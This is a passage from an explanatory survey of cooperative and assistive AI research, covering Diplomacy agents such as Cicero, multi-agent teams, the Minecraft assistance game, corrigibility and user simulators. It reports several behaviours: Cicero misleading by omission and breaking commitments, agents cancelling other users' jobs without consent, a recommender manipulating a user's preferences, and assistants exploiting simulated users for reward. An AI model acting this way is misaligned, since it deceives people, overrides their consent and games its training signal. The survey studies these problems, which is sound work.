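The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games and eventually rose slightly above its starting level, because fewer agents were picking at any time. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps, and the agents learned to use it on their rivals rather than to restrain their own picking. When only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. The total harvest doesn't show these differences, so Perolat and colleagues also measured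 how equal, sustainable and peaceful each group was.

### How exploration breaks cooperation

Learning by trial and error can itself undermine cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The table gives the agent's own payoff.

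| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | −D |
| **Agent defects** | 1 + D | 0 |

One network chose the moves of all 900 agents, using only each agent's own last move and those of its neighbours as input. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated once learning was switched off. Cooperation also fell as D, the gain from defecting, increased. Training remained stable, but the values the network assigned to cooperating and defecting moved closer together.

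One plausible reason is that an agent benefits from cooperating only if this makes its neighbours more likely to cooperate later, and neighbours that often act at random respond less. Weng and Lee emphasise that the network was trained on experience pooled from every agent and stage of training, without information about how much the agents were exploring at the time. When they added the exploration level and training progress to its input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, which is fairly good evidence that the missing information mattered.

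The evidence against sharing a network is weaker. Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Heavy exploration harmed these groups less, but they cooperated much less overall. The researchers set the threshold for collapse at a cooperation rate of 55% for the single network and only 15% for the groups.

### Seven players and no binding agreements

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls a majority wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then submits orders at the same time, one for each unit. A unit can support another player's attack, and most players need such help to advance, but the rules don't enforce promises to give it.

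If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule divides the points according to the squares of the players' supply centres:

player i's score = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

If three surviving players hold 14, 12 and 8 centres, they score about 49%, 36% and 16%. The total is fixed, so the seven players cannot all gain at once, but two can gain together at a third player's expense until one would gain more by attacking its ally.

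### Why self-play does not fit human players

Researchers first worked on a version without conversation, called no-press or Gunboat Diplomacy, in which players can signal their intentions only through moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, where self-play has the same advantage as in chess. With seven players, its results depended on which agents it played with. Six copies of DORA beat a single agent based on human data by a wide margin, but a single DORA playing with six such agents did no better than average.

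DORA had found one of many possible equilibria, and it played radically differently from people. A move that one copy of DORA treats as an offer of alliance may look like an attack to a person. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that even when self-play started from a model of human play, it drifted away from strategies that work with people.

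### Human-regularised search

The remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed model of human play, like the one in the training of the Hanabi proxies. An algorithm called piKL applies it while planning each turn. It starts from a behaviour-cloned model τ of human players and gives each action a probability of

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) is the action's expected value given the other players' predicted moves, and λ is the temperature. The symbol ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting policy maximises expected value minus λ times its distance from the human model.

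Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.2.

| Temperature λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

At a very high temperature, differences in value barely affect the policy, so it copies people, including their mistakes. At a temperature close to zero, the policy takes the most valuable move almost every time, however odd it would look to a person. Since each player's values depend on what the others do, piKL repeats the calculation for all players and averages the results as it goes.

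*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested piKL at two temperatures. At 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned model and scored much higher in play. At 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search without the penalty.

People vary in how closely they follow the usual moves, so Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues drew λ from a range of values when predicting other players. Their agent, Diplodocus, chose its own moves with a low λ. It therefore predicted humanlike play from others but could depart from it when doing so improved its expected result. The researchers used the same search during self-play training, which kept the practice games close to human ones.

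They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. The penalty did not rule out surprising moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players would often take as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position.

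### Cicero: tying words to moves

Later in 2022, Meta added conversation. Its agent Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe in detail, combined this kind of planning with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the language model on about 40,000 human games with 12.9 million messages. A model that only imitated those messages would propose moves that sounded natural but served no plan, so they tied each message to an intent, a set of planned moves for the speaker and the recipient:

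1. They selected situations in which players appeared to have been truthful about their orders, and trained a model to predict moves from conversations.
2. They used this model to label every message in the training data with the moves it implied.
3. They trained the language model to write each message given its label, the board and the earlier conversation.
4. During play, the planner supplied the moves. For Cicero, these were the moves it currently intended to make. For the recipient, the planner chose the move that would help Cicero most among those the recipient was likely to accept.
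5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) bases its messages on a plan of moves for itself and its partners. If it is playing France and its plan has England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the language model might ask England for that support. Before filtering, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a model given the board state but not the plan.

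Messages also affected the planner's predictions, because they were an input to the human model τ. Imitation alone would have made Cicero easy to fool. In the recorded games, a message such as "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" usually followed a real agreement, so a pure imitator might leave Paris even if nobody had agreed to anything. Cicero's planner also estimated the move's value, so Cicero could refuse to make it.

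Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that they were playing with an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

### Cooperation or tactics

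These results do not show how much the conversation helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that some opponents were bots. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat were equally likely to win. In each of the seven countries, it also finished with more supply centres on average than human players did.

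People were better than Cicero at persuasion. Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded what every player planned to do. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of attempts with other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

In a separate experiment, seven copies of Cicero played one another 180 times, and only three could send messages. Meaningful messages about moves brought an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more. This supports the view that Cicero won mainly through tactics, but copies of one agent may need little conversation to predict each other. Testing how much Cicero's messages helped with people would require games in which Cicero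 was silent but the people could still talk.

### Whether Cicero deceived

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. The claim has a reasonable basis, since Cicero's messages reflected the moves it planned at the time. But Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version at the end of the turn. A promise could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent but not the moves Cicero played, and nothing required Cicero to tell the other player about the change.

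Cicero could also mislead by omission. *AI Finds A Way* reports that Cicero sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage. One of its filters was built to do this by blocking messages that would lower the expected value of its planned move, such as warnings to a player about an attack.

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deception even if the player simply changed plans, because the listener ends up with a false belief. By this measure, 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people were deceptive, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The comparison is rough because only about half the cases the detector flagged were real.

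The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages between people. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to people. A reputation for honesty matters in a game of alliances, but Cicero had little means of building one because it considered only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not the relationship over the whole game.

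### General language models at the board

By 2025, general language models could play full Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a written description of the board, the legal moves and its own diary of relationships. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. However, 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

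Conversation appeared to hurt o3's performance. It led Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without conversation but by only 0.65 with it, which is too small a lead to be reliable. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships with its allies made it less likely to take their territory.

In another test, a model playing Turkey was told to win over players that all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Another small model, Mistral-Small, controlled all the other players, so the result is better evidence of that model's weaknesses than of how to persuade people.

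Prompts also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France when told to play aggressively, up from three. A poor result may therefore reflect a cautious prompt more than a lack of ability. Much stronger models have appeared since, and no people took part in these games.

*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play Diplomacy without conversation. The model averaged a score of 23.0% against six copies of earlier agents, including Cicero. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. None of the agents in this comparison used search.

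In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that players in human games who discussed specific moves or built rapport tended to gain more supply centres, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.20. These correlations are modest, and players who are already doing well may have more to discuss. Models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on human games brought them closer.

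### When every user has an agent

Diplomacy players know that they are rivals. People who send their own AI agents to book appointments or share a budget may not realise that their requests compete. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. They used finished language models, which had not trained together for these tasks, in four simulated settings:

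- **Computing budget.** Researchers' agents share a budget too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Programmers' agents compete to get software fixes accepted before a deadline.
- **Clinic.** Patients' agents seek urgent appointments in a full calendar, so the clinic must move somebody else's routine visit.
- **Personal assistants.** Agents arrange a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one user has a particular request.

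The teams did worse in all four. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message each other. The first two rows show the percentage of the best achievable value, and the third shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
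|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the team. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the ordering agent often placed the order before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 games, 45.5% succeeded without any change, and 73.1% succeeded with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

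As the budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader told to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, also above the coordinator. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a coordinator, but each setting needed a different fix, and independent users may have nobody with the authority to impose one.

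Agents that are too alike can also waste a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. They left less of it unused when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Similar agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, which crowds one service and leaves another idle.

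The users in *Worse Together* were simulated, and the researchers assigned the value of each job. Real users might not accept those values. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per game, according to a Claude model that judged the records. Opus 5 never did this. Games in which agents interfered this way usually scored higher than other games in the same scenario, because the score was based on completed work, regardless of whether the owner of a cancelled job would have agreed.

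## A building assistant in Minecraft: helping without being told the goal

In the cases so far, the designer or the rules of the game settled what counts as success, such as a kill, a delivered soup or a supply centre. Someone who wants help with a job has a goal of their own, and the helper has to find out what it is. An assistance game describes this situation with two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters, written θ, that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows them. The two players together try to maximise

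J = expected value of Σ γᵗ R(state, human's action, assistant's action; θ)

The human knows the goal θ when choosing actions. The assistant knows only the initial probability of each possible goal and what has happened since, including all of the human's actions. Once the designer fixes a model of the human, finding the best assistant becomes a single-agent problem in which the human's goal is the hidden part of the state.

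### Act, watch or ask

Suppose a person building a house has left a gap in the wall for either a door or a window. The right choice earns the team 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. If the assistant believes with probability p that the person wants a door, putting one in is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The assistant could instead watch the person's next move before acting. Suppose this move indicates the right goal 80% of the time, and acting a step later makes the result worth 10% less. The assistant could also ask the person, which would identify the goal with certainty but interrupt them.

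| Belief in a door | Act now | Watch, then act | Ask, if it costs 0.2 | Ask, if it costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the assistant is 95% sure the person wants a door, it should put one in. Watching for another step would only delay the same choice, because a door would still be more likely even if the person's next move suggested a window. At 50% or 70%, the assistant should ask if a question would be only a small burden on the person, and watch otherwise. The designer needs no separate rule for when to ask or hold back, since both follow from maximising a reward that the assistant is unsure about.

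### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A human and an assistant build in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The goal is a house from a collection that people designed in an earlier project. The human sees the house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant cannot see it.

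At each step, a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. The assistant can therefore watch or act, but it has no way to ask. If d is the number of placements and breakages still needed to finish the house, the shared reward is

R = d(before the step) − d(after the step)

Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

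PPO, which had done well in StarCraft, barely learned to help. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, partly because it also depended on the human's actions. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it mainly learned not to place any. The best PPO version, which was rewarded only for its own blocks, built 7% of the house. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant may learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

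### Predicting the goal, then planning

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible moves before choosing one. Such a search must work out what each move leads to. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on a goal the assistant cannot see, so the algorithm learns to predict both. Its network has a memory of the game so far and four outputs:

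- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's actions looks.
- **Value:** the return to expect from the present situation.
- **Goal:** for every location, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each thing the human might do next.

The search repeats these steps 100 times before each move in training:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favouring those with a high estimated value, a high policy output and few earlier tries.
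2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions and work out the resulting state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over possible goals. If a location has a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of staying empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, take the network's estimate of its value and use it to update the actions that led there.

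The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. After each batch of play, training moves the policy output towards the search's choices and the value output towards the returns that followed. It also corrects the goal prediction using the true blueprint, and the prediction of the human's actions using the moves the human actually made. Another loss term slows changes to the goal prediction, because the network's predictions tended to be biased towards the houses it had seen most recently.

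Laidlaw and colleagues tested both algorithms on unfamiliar houses with a behaviour-cloned human model:

| Helper | House completed | Blocks the human model placed or broke | Share of the house the helper built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it stopped searching after training and relied on its policy output, so its lead does not come from extra computation during play. Without a memory, it gave no useful help, which makes sense because most of the evidence about the goal comes from the person's earlier actions.

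### A simulated builder

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a realistic simulated person. They recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them alone and half with help from an experienced Minecraft player, and compared several kinds of models of a human builder. The table shows how much of a house each model had finished when working alone.

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
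|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 80% | 95% |
| AlphaZero, trained only for reward | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 26% | 75% | 91% |

The reward-trained model was far too fast and predicted people's moves badly. The clone predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and slowed it down. PiKL, the method from Diplomacy that combines a clone with planning, predicted almost as well and worked at about a human pace. Assistants trained with piKL models also did best when paired with the other human models, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these for the remaining tests.

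### Imitation, ratings and sixteen builders

Many AI assistants begin by imitating people. To compare this approach with AssistanceZero, the researchers used 10,000 simulated games to train a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint. This assistant acted only when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. They made a second assistant by fine-tuning the network to copy the expert helper in their recordings. Working alone, the piKL builder had to place or break blocks 245 times. The two imitation assistants each saved it four or five of these actions, and AssistanceZero saved it about 65.

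Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of these four rounds varied, and people did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Their ratings were therefore consistent with the effort they saved, whereas in Hanabi the team's score was a poor guide to which partners people liked.

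Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The comparison with imitation is less one-sided than it looks from the ratings. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recordings of an expert helper to copy, while AssistanceZero also had a reward and about eight million steps of practice. The result is good evidence that training with an assistance game makes better use of a few recordings, but it doesn't show how well imitation would do with thousands.

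The other standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an assistant to give answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that raters can be fooled by an answer that only looks helpful, and that rating one answer at a time discourages clarifying questions. They did not test this method in Minecraft, because a rater could hardly judge whether the assistant should have moved left or up. The claim that assistance games work better than ratings has therefore not yet been tested. It also depends on the program being able to check every block against the true blueprint during training, which was possible in Minecraft, but most things people want help with have no blueprint.

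### When the human model is wrong

An assistant can infer a person's goal from their move only if it assumes something about how people choose moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a plausible assumption can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, one block already stands on another. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a shape that needs two more at the side. The person places one block, then the robot places one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

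Suppose the robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the two-sided shape must then start at the side, while someone who wants the L is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial belief in the two-sided shape, a block at the side changes it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.25, the new belief is 0.4, so the L is still more likely. The robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and also completes an L. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the other shape cannot get it.

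Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects people to choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants the L can make that clear by placing the first block on top, so the robot infers that a first block at the side means the other shape. The team can then build either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. They prove that this solution is optimal in games where each goal has its own signalling move and signalling doesn't reduce the team's reward.

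The remedy can make the robot do worse with people who aren't signalling. A person who wants an L may start at the side because either block will do, and the new robot would then build the wrong shape. With b at 0.25, the original robot averages 1.5 points with both kinds of people. The new one averages 2 with people who signal and 1.25 with people who don't, so it does better overall only if more than a third of people signal. However, the researchers' main argument, which is a good one, is that the new robot gives people more control. A person who gets the wrong shape from it can learn to signal next time, but no signal would work with the original robot.

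Another approach is for both sides to learn over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for this. Over T rounds, they guarantee the team at least 63% of the total reward that the best pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The bound on the shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, or fourfold if the players share a string of random numbers. But the guarantee assumes that the human follows an algorithm too.

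The Minecraft study is the best evidence that a model of human behavior can be good enough for building an assistant. A model based on five people produced an assistant that helped sixteen others, at least in a task where almost every useful move leaves a visible block.

### Goals that nobody listed

The Minecraft assistant can consider an enormous number of houses, but only as arrangements of blocks in its grid. It could not represent a wish for a house that looks welcoming, or for the fun of building the roof alone. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the designer's list with goals in ordinary language that can change during a conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation,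 drops unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The assistant acts on sets that win most of their comparisons and can ask about those that don't.

On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking always found the right answer when the candidates included it. When the model had to write the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, slightly below the 37% of a model that answered the question directly. Quiz answers are a rough stand-in for a user's wishes, but the result suggests that thinking of the right goal is much harder than recognising it. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. The users in these tests were simulated, and language models did most of the judging.

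### Knowing a preference is not enough

People also care how an assistant helps. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose goal is working software throughout, but who accepts an assistant's suggestions quickly at first, wants explanations after it makes some mistakes, and relaxes again once it proves reliable.

In *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots help simulated people with tasks such as eating, brushing their teeth and scratching an itch. The people differ in how much force and speed they like and how much they mind repeated touches. A large part of the shared reward depends on these preferences. If someone prefers speeds between 0.06 and 0.14 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.18 gets about 14% of the reward for speed.

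The robot does not have to infer any of this, because it receives the preferred ranges and their importance as numbers. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained it with five partners who cared especially about speed, then tested it with 625 others. It scored clearly lower with the new partners, almost entirely because it served their preferences badly. It probably had too little practice with other preferences to learn how to act on the numbers.

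The researchers chose the five partners to make the test hard. The gap shrank considerably when they trained with more partners or drew the training and test partners at random from the same population. A developer who knows the range of future users can therefore prevent much of the problem. No real people took part, and simulated partners with a few numerical preferences are much simpler than a patient who finds a particular touch unpleasant.

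### When the goal moves

The participants in Minecraft had a blueprint on the screen and built the same house five times, so they had little reason to change their minds. Outside such a study, people often work out what they want as they go. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that choices, tools and even questions shape preferences. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. The option to ask about the door relied on the person already having an answer that the question would not affect.

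An assistant that can change what people want may find that easier than giving them what they want now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100. It would turn him into a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, n steps of conspiracy theories are worth

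−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

Leaving him alone is worth 0, so influencing him pays off after more than two steps. The researchers compared eight objectives that a designer might choose instead. Four of them show the difficulty:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turns him into a believer | Rewards changing him |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a believer if he started as one |
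| Bob's at the end | Turns him into a believer, even in a single step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing but inaction |

An ordinary assistance game draws the goal once and scores everything against it, as in the second row. That seems the safest of the simple choices for Bob, but it can also go badly. Another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that follows his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It can remove the system's incentive to convert Bob, but a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

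Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People help friends whose wishes change, and usually do so acceptably, without a theory of which wishes should count. Kanwal and Tran propose judging an assistant by how it affects a person's preferences over time, for instance by whether the person would endorse the changes on reflection and whether the changes came about without manipulation. This standard is sensible, but they have not yet turned it into a reward an assistant could learn from.

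Assuming that the player's goal stays fixed is a harmless simplification when a house takes twenty minutes to build. The Minecraft assistant might handle a small change of plan by treating it as a correction, although nobody trained or tested it for that. The assumption is much harder to defend for an assistant that someone consults every day for a year, because some of that person's wishes may by then have come from the assistant.

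## Chat assistants trained on simulated users

The simulated builder in Minecraft had a blueprint, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a personal statement may have only a rough idea of what they want. Training an assistant to handle this through conversations with large numbers of people would be slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the person. This user simulator receives a description of the user's goal, writes the user's messages and reacts to the assistant's replies.

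### Judging a reply by what follows

Rating one reply at a time can discourage clarifying questions, as Laidlaw and colleagues argued. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for the conversation it leads to:

1. The assistant replies to the conversation so far, without seeing the description of the user's goal.
2. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, answers as the user, and the two continue for a few more turns.
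3. A program scores the extended conversation.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 from the same reply, because the conversation could go several ways, and averages the scores.
5. The learning algorithm makes replies with high averages more likely. It can be PPO or a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

The score for a conversation is

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement rating

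The task score compares the final result with a reference answer. The middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Suppose a draft based on wrong guesses leads to a task score of 0.4, a length penalty of 0.6 and an engagement rating of 0.3, for a total of 0.1. If the assistant instead asked a question first and the values were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, the total would be 1.1, even though the user would wait longer for a draft.

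In one coding example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant's function also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The user corrected it, but the final program still failed its tests. The trained assistant first asked what the user needed, and its program passed. A judge that scored single replies for helpfulness had rated the untrained assistant's code above the trained assistant's questions.

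Wu and colleagues trained an assistant with 8 billion parameters to help with documents, code and mathematics. They compared it with the same model without that training, prompted to ask questions. In simulated document writing, the best-rated trained version scored 92 out of 100 for engagement, and the prompted model scored 62. Task performance, measured by similarity to the reference article, improved much less, from 35.0 to 36.8. Training directly rewarded a language model's rating of engagement, which weakens the engagement result as evidence.

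Training also made the assistant ask for clarification more often, even when the question was clear. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### What 201 writers thought

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement, each with one of the three assistants. Conversations lasted at least eight turns. Among people who used the trained assistant, 57% gave the finished document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. They also spent 10.4% less time than people with the untrained model and 15.6% less than people with the prompted one.

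One participant complained that the untrained model agreed with "pretty much everything". Participants liked that the trained assistant made them think of new points, though one said it asked for information they had already given.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn something useful from a simulated user. It is weaker evidence for scoring whole conversations, because assistants trained on single replies did worse in simulation but no participant used one. The document task also assumed that the user wanted to recreate an existing article, of which the simulator was given a summary, but a person writing a personal statement is usually still deciding what to say.

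### How an assistant exploits its simulator

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, including behavior that works only because the simulated user is unrealistic. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, give several examples. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, so a tutor trained with it can earn reward without learning to explain well. A simulated patient volunteers every symptom, so a medical assistant need not learn which questions to ask. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine, so a shopping assistant need not learn to find out what the buyer cares about.

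Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, trace much of the problem to a lack of variety in the simulator's replies, which they call simulator collapse. Because the simulator keeps giving the same few kinds of reply, the assistant learns a narrow strategy that works on them but fails with other simulators and with people.

This lack of variety comes partly from how developers tune language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that people comparing answers tend to favour familiar-sounding text. Training on their choices pushes a model towards its most typical answer, which is called mode collapse. Mode collapse may be harmless in an assistant that answers factual questions, but a simulator has to stand in for many different people.

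Yu and colleagues give a formal account of the collapse, and a small calculation shows the basic effect. Let q(k) be the share of simulated users of type k, and S(π, k) the success rate of strategy π with that type. Training maximises

J(π; q) = Σ q(k) × S(π, k)

Among real people, the share of type k is p(k), and the expected success of strategy π is J(π; p). Suppose an assistant asks people to donate to charity. Facts persuade 40% of people, and the rest need another approach. The simulator plays someone whom facts persuade in 90% of conversations. A strategy of only reciting facts always works with the first type and never with the second, while a flexible strategy works 70% of the time with both.

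| Strategy | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Recite facts | 90% | 40% |
| Find out what matters to the person | 70% | 70% |

Training therefore picks the strategy that is worse for people. For any strategy, the gap between the two success rates can be at most

½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

which is 50 percentage points here. The narrow strategy loses all 50. A strategy chosen at random would usually lose less, but training selects strategies for their success with the simulator, and so favours those that depend on its habits.

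The mismatch between simulated and real users grows with the length of the conversation. For example, a simulator might give its typical reply 90% of the time at each of five turns, while people give that reply 40% of the time. Conversations consisting entirely of typical replies would then make up 59% of the assistant's practice but only 1% of its conversations with people.

### More varied replies, or simulators that learn

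Yu and colleagues' first remedy changes only how the simulator produces a reply. With Verbalized Sampling, the simulator writes several possible replies and estimates a probability for each, and a program draws one. The simulator tends to give the most typical reply when asked for only one, so asking for several brings out less typical replies too.

In the charity example, the flexible strategy wins whenever facts persuade fewer than 70% of simulated users, so the simulator does not have to match the true figure of 40%. More variety can therefore help even if the model estimates people's behavior poorly, as long as somebody might give the unusual replies.

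The second remedy, Co-Training, replaces the fixed simulator with a population of simulators that train alongside the assistant. A strategy that exploits one simulator's habits may fail with another, or stop working once that simulator changes. Unlike the frozen partners in Fictitious Co-Play, these simulators could develop private conventions with the assistant, so the important test is how well the assistant works with users from outside the population.

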